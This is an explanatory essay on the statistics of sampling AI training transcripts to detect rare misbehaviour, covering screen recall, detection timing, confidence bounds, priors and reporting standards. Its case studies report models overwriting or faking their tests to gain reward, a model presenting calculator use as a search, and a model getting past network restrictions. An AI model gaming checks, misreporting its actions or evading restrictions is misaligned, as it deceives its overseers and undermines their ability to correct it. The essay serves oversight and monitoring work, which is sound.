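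But screening every transcript doesn't guarantee any particular level of recall, and recall can differ between behaviours. A screen with an average recall of 80% might catch every instance of four kinds of misconduct and none of a fifth. People could then read every flagged transcript carefully and never see the fifth kind. A team can test the screen on hundreds of planted instances with little human time, but it can plant only kinds of misconduct it already knows about. When a developer reports that people reviewed everything suspicious, they reviewed only what the screen flagged.

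A team can catch behaviour that the screen never flags only by reading unflagged transcripts, so it should decide how much of the flagged pile it needs to read. Suppose it has time for 3,000 transcripts. If it reads all 1,040 flagged ones and 1,960 unflagged ones, it has an 86% chance of catching a behaviour that the screen never flags and that occurs in 0.1% of episodes. If it reads only 75 flagged transcripts and 2,925 unflagged ones, that chance rises to 95%, and it still has a 95% chance of catching the behaviour in the original example. The second plan is better for finding out which behaviours occur, but a team that wants to know how often the flagged behaviour occurs should read the whole flagged pile.

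## Repeated checks during a training run

The calculations so far use one base rate for the whole run, but a rewarded hack that starts in one episode in 100,000 may end up in half of all episodes. A team that reads a few transcripts at every stage will probably miss the hack while it is rare and find it once it has spread. To choose how many transcripts to read at a given check, the team needs to know how far the hack is likely to have spread by then.

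### Bad episodes before the first one that someone reads

Suppose a team reads a constant fraction f of all transcripts throughout the run, chosen at random. They then have the same chance, f, of reading each bad episode. On average, 1/f bad episodes will occur up to and including the first one they read, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. This average is the same whether the rate of bad episodes rises quickly, rises slowly or stays flat.

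If the team reads one transcript in 2,000, an average of 2,000 bad episodes will have occurred by the time someone reads one. The median is lower, at about 1,390, because a few long waits pull the average up. In one case in twenty, the number is about 5,990 or more. If readers notice only half of the bad episodes they read, all three figures double.

By this result, a developer that wants an average of no more than 100 bad episodes before a reader finds one has to read 1% of all transcripts, or 10,000 from a run of a million. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* uses a similar calculation to estimate how often to test people to find new clusters of infection before they exceed a given average size.

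The result does not help catch a behaviour that occurs only a few hundred times. If a run contains 500 bad episodes and the team reads one transcript in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of reading at least one of them.

### A rate that doubles every hundred steps

Training proceeds in *steps*, in which the model makes a batch of attempts (episodes) and the algorithm then adjusts the model. Suppose each step has 1,000 episodes, and a hack appears in 0.001% of episodes at first, with that rate doubling every 100 steps. If a team reads 50 transcripts per 100 steps, spread evenly, it is again reading one transcript in 2,000.

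Plant-disease researchers have worked out how common an infection will be when inspectors first find it. The formula of Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, applies to infections that grow exponentially while inspectors sample at a steady pace. With no delay between sampling and finding, it becomes:

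rate at first finding = −ln(1 − x) × r / (s × n)

Here r is the growth rate per step, n is the number of transcripts read per step, s is reader sensitivity, and x is the chance that the first finding comes at or below this rate. If the behaviour's rate doubles every 100 steps, r is 0.00693. With n = 0.5 and perfect readers (s = 1), the median rate at the first finding is 0.96%, and the first finding has a 95% chance of coming before the rate passes about 4.2%. The table compares this with ten times as much reading.

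| Transcripts read per 100 steps | Chance of a finding by this point | Step | Rate of the hack | Bad episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 990 | 0.96% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 95% | 1,200 | 4.2% | 5,990 |
| 500 | 50% | 660 | 0.10% | 140 |
| 500 | 95% | 870 | 0.42% | 600 |

Reading ten times as many transcripts brings the first finding forward by about 330 steps, which is how long the hack takes to become ten times as common. If the hack's frequency doubled every ten steps, the extra reading would gain only 33 steps. In both cases, a tenth as many bad episodes occur before the first finding, so training rewards the hack far fewer times before anyone can step in.

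Laboratories that watch for new virus variants have found that they can sequence far fewer samples if they accept finding a variant a little later. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) considers a variant that starts with one case among 10,000 infected people and grows by about 10% a day. To have a 95% chance of finding it within 30 days, when it would make up 0.2% of infections, a laboratory has to sequence 158 samples a day, or 1,106 a week. It needs only 196 a week to have the same chance of finding the variant before it passes 1% of infections on day 47.

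A delay between an episode and its reading also raises the behaviour's rate at first finding. In the full formula of Mastin and colleagues, a delay of λ multiplies that rate by e^(rλ). If readers are 100 steps behind, a hack that doubles every 100 steps will be twice as common when they find it, the same increase that halving the reading would cause. A team that draws transcripts continuously but reads them only every 300 steps can let the hack grow eightfold between readings.

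Whether a faster check is worth its extra cost depends on how quickly the behaviour spreads. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding a disease of rhododendrons that spreads by about 0.3% a day. A portable test costing £16 per plant, including the visit, could detect infection 11 days earlier than a £10 visual inspection, but was somewhat less sensitive. Getting the same result with the test cost 1.9 times as much as with visual inspection. The test would have been the better choice only if the disease had spread by more than about 6% a day. Similarly, a team can wait for a slow, careful reader if the behaviour is spreading slowly, but not if it doubles overnight.

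### A model that learned to overwrite its tests

In a small public experiment, researchers observed a much faster rise than the one in the table. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. Nobody told the model that it could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The model earned a small reward for correct formatting and a much larger one for passing either the real tests or its own replacement.

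Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts, or about one in 1,100. Each training step had 256 attempts, 16 per problem. In every run the researchers observed with the loophole open and no countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. In a test after 200 steps, the model hacked in 79% of attempts. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the evaluation function.

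To estimate roughly what small checks would have found during the run, we can assume for illustration that the rate grew by a constant factor per step from 0.09% to 50% over 90 steps, doubling about every ten steps. We also assume that someone reads 20 random answers at each of five points.

| Step | Assumed rate | Chance of a hack among these 20 answers | Chance of having found one by now |
|---|---|---|---|
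| 0 | 0.09% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 7% | 9% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 26% | 32% |
| 60 | 6% | 71% | 81% |
| 80 | 25% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Reading 100 answers would thus almost certainly have exposed the hack before it took over, although the first two checks would probably have found nothing. The chance of finding it first exceeds one half at step 60, when about one attempt in sixteen is already a hack. A run took about three hours, so the team would have had less than half an hour between step 60 and step 90 to read the answers, understand the hack and stop the run. Large training runs last much longer, but events could happen in the same order.

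It is hard to predict when such a rise will happen. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on similar programming problems, using two small Qwen models. All but 20 of the runs had the same kind of loophole, and in those 20 the model could write answers that fitted only the visible examples. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach that point. Onset tended to come earlier when training began with easy problems and when the model made more attempts per problem, probably because more attempts gave it more chances to stumble on the hack.

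Even runs with identical settings differed. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by an average of 23.5%. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model did better on the larger one, with an error of 11.3%. A developer could use such forecasts to decide when to read more transcripts. But fitting the simulator requires a detector that labels the hack in every attempt, so it can't forecast a behaviour nobody has thought of.

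Early counts can also mislead a reader about which odd behaviour to worry about. In the runs with visible examples, many answers contained incorrect code that passed because the examples didn't expose the error. Answers with the expected outputs written directly into the code were much rarer at first, but they eventually dominated training.

Some models try to exploit a loophole from the start of training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of attempts from the first step. Reading twenty answers on the first day would probably have been enough to notice this. These early attempts failed, but they were the best warning of the successful hacks that became dominant later, when the models switched to replacing the tests with print statements that always passed.

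### Behaviour that stays rare

Every problem in the Qwen experiment offered the loophole, and using it earned full marks. A behaviour can stay rare if either condition is missing. If only one environment in a thousand has a loophole, and all environments get equal numbers of episodes, the hack can't appear in more than 0.1% of episodes, however strongly training rewards it. A behaviour that seldom earns a reward, such as a failed attempt to get round a network restriction, may not become more common.

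Later checks are then no more likely to succeed than early ones, and repeated checks help only by increasing the total number of transcripts read. Twenty checks of 50 transcripts have the same 9.5% chance of catching a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% as one check of 1,000. Mythos Preview got past its network restrictions during training at roughly that 0.01% rate. For a 95% chance, the team would need 600 checks of 50.

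The cap on a hack confined to one environment also fails if hacking spreads to others. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, rewarding a hack on one problem could make hacks on other problems more likely, and some problems had a much stronger effect than others. The three problems with the strongest effects all produced shortcuts such as returning memorised outputs. This evidence comes from a fitted model rather than direct measurement, but it is a reason to take a hack seriously even if it appears in only one environment.

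### When to read

A team that can read a fixed number of transcripts can spread its reading evenly over the run or concentrate it where it expects trouble. The table compares three schedules for reading 1,000 transcripts from a run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 episodes per step and new environments added at step 500. The second and third schedules each spread half the reading evenly over the run and put the other half into a single stretch of 100 steps.

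| Behaviour | Even reading | Extra after the change (steps 500–600) | Extra near the end (steps 900–1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout the run | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1% in steps 500–600 only | 63% | 99.6% | 39% |
| 1% in steps 900–1,000 only | 63% | 39% | 99.6% |

If a behaviour occurs at a constant rate, the reading schedule does not affect the chance of catching it. Extra reading just after new environments are introduced helps catch a loophole that the model is already using at that point. Extra reading is also useful after a grader change, because a new grader can suddenly start rewarding a behaviour in environments that have not changed. Extra reading near the end helps catch behaviour concentrated late in training, but any finding then comes when most of the training is complete.

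Reading at an even rate works best when a hack becomes more common slowly. Suppose a hack in the new environments starts at 0.01% of all episodes at step 500 and doubles every 50 steps. With even reading, the median first finding comes at step 830, after about 690 bad episodes. Putting the extra reading just after the change delays it to about step 870, after 1,170 bad episodes, because most of that reading happens while the hack is still too rare to find. Putting the extra reading near the end delays it to step 880, after 1,390 bad episodes.

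Models can also start using different hacks at different times. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against graders that used written criteria. Models tended to exploit the graders' biases about tone and wording early in training, and began to exploit a bias towards self-praise later. Someone who read transcripts closely only at the start could have missed the self-praise.

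No single schedule is best for every run. *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance* derives how often to test for new pathogens from how frequently they emerge, how fast they grow, how much each case costs and how easy they are to detect. A developer can rarely estimate all four. A reasonable default is to read steadily throughout the run, which limits the number of bad episodes before a first finding, and to read more after every change of environments or graders. If the number of episodes per step rises, the amount of reading must rise with it, or f will fall.

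### Looking at the results more than once

If a team finds the behaviour in a transcript, that shows the behaviour occurs, however many times the team has checked. Repeated checks can make estimates of its rate less reliable, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a team that decided beforehand when to stop reading. If the team stops when it sees a certain result, the interval can miss the true rate much more often than 5% of the time.

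Suppose the true rate is a constant 1%, and a team wants to report that it is below 1%. The team reads 299 transcripts and makes the claim if all are clean. Otherwise it reads on to 473 and makes the claim if it has found no more than one instance, then to 628 with no more than two, 773 with no more than three, and 913 with no more than four. Each of these rules alone would lead to a false claim about 5% of the time. A team that tries them in turn has about a 12% chance of making a false claim, and the chance keeps rising if it continues with more checks.

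Stopping at the first finding distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If a team reads transcripts until it finds one instance and reports a rate of 1/n, where n is the number read, its estimates will average about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. Early findings produce very high estimates, and late ones don't lower the average enough to compensate.

A *confidence sequence* avoids these problems. It is a series of intervals, updated as the data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore check the interval after each transcript and stop whenever it likes. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) build theirs from imaginary bets in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. A simple version shows how this works.

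The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or more. The odds are the inverse of those in the earlier sequential plan, so each clean transcript raises the stake by about 0.9% and each finding divides it by ten. If the rate is exactly 1%, the stake stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the team can report a rate below 1%, no matter how often it has checked.

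With no findings, the stake reaches 20 after 332 transcripts, compared with 299 for a single planned look. With one finding, it takes 587, compared with 473. The extra reading is modest, and it allows readers to stop at any time. A full confidence sequence uses such bets against every possible rate at once and keeps the rates whose stakes are still below 20.

Gao and colleagues also use language models to reduce human work. The models judge every item, and people label a random selection, weighted towards items where the human label is hardest to predict. Every item has some chance of being selected, so the result stays valid even if the models are biased. In a test on news headlines, people had to label an average of 616 headlines to narrow the interval for the share of misinformation to ten percentage points, compared with 742 for the best competing method.

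In that test, however, 55% of the headlines were misinformation. An interval ten points wide is useful for a rate near one half, but it is too wide to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. The 17% saving also may not carry over to rare behaviour, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Their method also assumes that people label without error and that the rate stays constant, which is a serious limitation during training. In the simple version, a team could raise its stake to 20 using 332 clean transcripts from early in the run, when the hack was still rare, and then report a rate below 1% just as the hack was passing 10%. The team can reset its stake to 1 whenever the environments or graders change, so that old transcripts don't support claims about new conditions, but this doesn't help if the rate is rising between changes.

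## What a check that found nothing supports

A few hundred random transcripts will usually contain no instance of a rare behaviour, so many spot checks end with a report like "we read 300 transcripts and saw no sign of it". That report alone doesn't limit the behaviour's rate, because any limit depends on how the team drew the transcripts, which episodes they came from, who read them and what the readers were looking for.

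| How the team got its 300 clean transcripts | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole run, with readers who miss nothing | 1% of episodes |
| At random from the whole run, with readers who notice half the instances | 2% of episodes |
| Ten from each of 30 random environments, if all episodes in an environment behave alike | 9.5% of episodes |
| At random from coding episodes only | 1% of coding episodes, and no limit elsewhere |
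| By picking whatever looked suspicious | None |
| At random, with readers who can't recognise the behaviour | None |

A report of finding nothing is much easier to judge if the developer stated beforehand what rate its check could detect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and searched the responses for misbehaviour. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Because this hypothesis names a rate, later data can prove it wrong, which isn't possible for a report that says only "we saw no sign of it".

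Their results also show how much the source of a sample matters. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Someone who had read 10,000 of the simulated responses would most likely have found no cases and correctly calculated an upper bound of 0.03%, but the real rate was about 0.035%.

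### How a clean sample changes a belief

An upper bound does not give the probability that the behaviour occurs. To calculate that probability, a team needs a *prior*, the probability it assigned to the behaviour before reading the transcripts. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence to give a *posterior*, the probability after reading.

Suppose a team thinks it as likely as not that a model deletes tests in 0.1% of episodes, and that otherwise the model never does. If the model does delete tests at that rate, 100 random transcripts are all clean 90.5% of the time. If it never does, they are always clean. The posterior is therefore:

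0.905 / (0.905 + 1) = 47.5%

The team has spent about 17 hours reading and has hardly changed its mind. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the same calculation gives about 5%.

| Prior that the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of episodes | After 100 clean transcripts | After 1,000 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 27% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 89% | 77% | 31% |

If the previous model deleted tests and nobody has repaired the graders, 90% may be a fair prior probability that the behaviour is still there. Even after 3,000 clean transcripts, the probability is almost one in three.

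If the readers might be unable to recognise the behaviour, finding nothing can lower the probability that it is present only so far. With a prior of 50% and a 20% chance that they can't recognise it at all, that probability can't fall below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, however many transcripts they read without finding it.

The example also allows only two possibilities, while a real behaviour might be rarer than 0.1%. Suppose the team gives equal weight to three rates: zero, 0.01% and 0.1%. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the probability of the 0.1% rate falls from 33% to 3%, but that of the 0.01% rate rises from 33% to 41%. The team can be fairly sure that the behaviour isn't common, but is still nearly undecided about whether it occurs at all.

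### Whether to state a prior

Statisticians disagree about how much a prior should influence the result when a sample contains no events. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for stating a prior that reflects what people know. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, although there is no evidence that the new agent is more dangerous.

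Using a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because several priors are meant to be neutral and they give different limits. One common choice treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 300 clean transcripts, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99%, almost the same as the ordinary bound. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near the two ends of the range, gives 0.64%. Other priors in the same family can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. All of these priors give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is implausible for a rare reaction.

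Winkler and colleagues instead build a prior from the old agent's record. They centre it on 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% limit is 0.11% and the average estimate is 0.022%.

They also show that a cautious-looking bound can mislead when someone uses it in another calculation. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her doctors needed the test's false-positive rate to work out her chance of having the disorder. Using the rule-of-three upper limit for that rate gave a chance of about 2%, while an estimate based on all the available information gave about 5%. The limit overstated the false-positive rate, which made the disorder seem less likely. A developer whose screen has never raised a false alarm could make the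 same mistake by using the upper bound as the false-alarm rate, and so be too quick to dismiss the first flag.

The plain upper bound has the advantage of depending only on the sample and how the team drew it. Two people who disagree about the model can still agree on the bound, and each can combine it with their own prior. But with the prior that Winkler and colleagues chose for the contrast agent, a developer could read 100 clean transcripts and report a limit of about 0.16%, while the plain bound is 2.95%. Nearly all the difference comes from what the developer believed before reading them, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose an optimistic prior.

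A published report should therefore lead with the counts and the plain bound. If the developer also used a prior, it should state the prior separately so that others can replace it. The developer has a stronger case for using everything it knows when deciding privately whether to pause a run, because it bears the consequences if it fools itself.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

Readers who are looking for one behaviour often notice others. The pattern of those findings gives a rough estimate of how much they have yet to see. *Good–Turing estimation* does this with one division:

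chance that the next transcript shows a kind not yet seen ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / n

Suppose readers read 500 random transcripts and find nine kinds of odd behaviour, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is about 4/500, or 0.8%.

This works because each of the 500 transcripts would show a new kind to someone who had read the other 499 only if it contains one of the four kinds that appear once. Four of the 500 transcripts do, so about 0.8% of further transcripts should also show a new kind.

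Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence to find a given share of genetic variation. A team can plan its reading the same way. Another 500 transcripts should reveal at most about four new kinds, since 0.8% of 500 is four and some of the new kinds may repeat.

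The 0.8% is a rough figure, because a second sample of 500 could easily contain two kinds seen only once, or seven. General guarantees are much looser. One quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) holds however common or rare the kinds are, but it allows a 5% chance that the unseen share is almost eight percentage points above its average. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) states that no method can estimate the unseen share reliably, relative to its size, without some assumption about how the kinds are distributed. The estimate also depends on the readers' labels. If they file "invented a source" and "invented a measurement" under one heading, two kinds seen once become one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls.

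Above all, the estimate doesn't measure severity. In a run of ten million episodes, 0.8% is 80,000 episodes. All of them might contain a harmless formatting quirk, or a handful might contain an escape from the training environment. The estimate would also be the same whether one unseen kind of behaviour occurs in 0.8% of episodes or 800 kinds each occur in 0.001%.

If the readers find nothing odd, the formula gives zero. This is as misleading as any other estimate of zero, so the upper bound is more useful. Because the readers found no misconduct of any kind in 500 transcripts, the bound of 0.6% applies to all misconduct combined, including kinds that were not listed, provided that the readers would have recognised it.

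### Ten behaviours at once

A check that would probably catch any one behaviour may still miss one of several. Suppose ten behaviours each occur in 0.1% of episodes, and a team reads 2,995 transcripts, which gives it a 95% chance of catching each. If the detections are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of catching all ten, the team needs about a 99.5% chance of catching each, which takes 5,273 transcripts.

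Detections may not be independent. If the ten behaviours always appear together in the same episodes, the chance of catching them all is 95%. In the worst case, it is 50%.

The 60% matters most when a check has found something. A team that finds and repairs eight kinds of misconduct has little reason to think there were only eight. If a check finds nothing, however, the upper bound of 0.1% covers all ten behaviours combined.

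### From thousands of transcripts to millions of uses

Suppose 3,000 random transcripts from the end of training are clean, so the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is 0.1%. If users then give the model a million similar tasks, the bound allows a thousand instances. To limit the expected number to one, the team would need about three million clean transcripts.

The chance that all future uses will be clean shrinks quickly as their number grows. With the prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the chance that the next m uses are clean after n clean transcripts is:

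(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean transcripts, a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the next 3,000 uses will all be clean, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will. With the Jeffreys prior, the figures are 71% and 5.5%. Both priors are pessimistic about behaviour that may never happen, because neither gives any weight to a rate of exactly zero. Still, under either prior, 3,000 clean transcripts are not good evidence that a million uses will be clean.

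Large automated checks have the same weakness, but for rarer behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI recommends also using tests designed to provoke failures.

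### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that gets a clean answer may still have some chance of producing a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that a small test has not yet shown. For each prompt they measure an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. This might be one in 10,000 for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and larger sets of prompts tend to contain riskier ones.

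They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is often nearly linear in ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest in 10,000 is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is about 1.7%.

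Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the results with sets of up to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 when testing the total risk across prompts. For the riskiest prompt, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. For these requests, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

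In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate its probability directly, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. A smaller test counted any answer containing the keyword, and its forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would pass 50%. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. A forecast based on ten points can change a lot with a different set of prompts.

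Angell and colleagues estimated how likely any harmful answer was, instead of using fixed sentences, and found that these estimates predicted the worst case on new prompts well. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and randomly chose 30% of them to make the forecast and used the other 70% to check it. This made their test easier, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

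Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used 85,601 real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. All eleven models did worse than forecast for at least some sizes of deployment. At the least favourable size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models grew.

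Their explanation is that the small set may lack a rare kind of prompt that the large set contains. A line through the ordinary prompts then cannot predict the unusual ones, and no other forecast based only on ordinary prompts can do much better. The test was hard because each forecast used just 44 prompts, less than half the number in the smallest sets Jones and colleagues used. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as answer length, Schwarzer and Niekum more often found forecasts that were too high. The method therefore can't be relied on to err consistently high or consistently low.

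Another approach is to reach the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They could estimate the chance of extremely long answers from as few as 200 trials. But their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

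These forecasts can't make up for a small sample of transcripts after the fact. They require a measure of how close each transcript came to containing the behaviour, and a reader usually learns only whether it did. Training often includes several attempts at the same task, but 16 attempts without the behaviour are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from zero. A developer that wants such a forecast has to run selected tasks many more times, which takes a lot of computing for long sessions with tools.

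### What a report of a spot check should state

Suppose a developer writes in a published report, "We reviewed 600 training transcripts and found no evidence that the model tampers with tests." The table lists what else the developer should report, using invented details as examples.

| What to state | The invented report |
|---|---|
| The behaviour, as the team defined it before reading | The model edits, deletes or replaces a test file that the task did not ask it to change |
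| The episodes that the sample could have included | The 2 million coding episodes in a run of 5 million |
| How the team drew the sample, and how widely it spread | 600 at random, from 540 environments with 35 graders |
| What the readers saw, and how many planted instances they noticed | The model's reasoning and actions; 16 of 20 |
| Everything the readers found, and any transcripts they could not read | No tampering; three other oddities, each seen once; no unreadable transcripts |
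| Other checks for the same behaviour | None |
| The chance of catching the target rate | 38% for a rate of 0.1% |
| The upper bound, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided | 0.62% of coding episodes, one-sided, 95% |
| Any earlier rate or prior | The previous model tampered with tests in 0.3% of coding episodes |

Both percentages from the check assume that readers notice 80% of instances, as they did with the planted ones (16 out of 20). If they notice only 60%, which that result does not rule out, the bound rises to 0.83%. The three other oddities imply that about 0.5% of coding episodes show some kind of behaviour the readers have not yet seen.

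If the new model tampered with tests as often as the previous model did, a sample like this would still turn up nothing about 24% of the time, so the developer can't claim with much confidence that the model has improved. It can claim that the model probably tampers with tests in fewer than 12,500 of the 2 million coding episodes, and it should add that nobody checked the other 3 million episodes.
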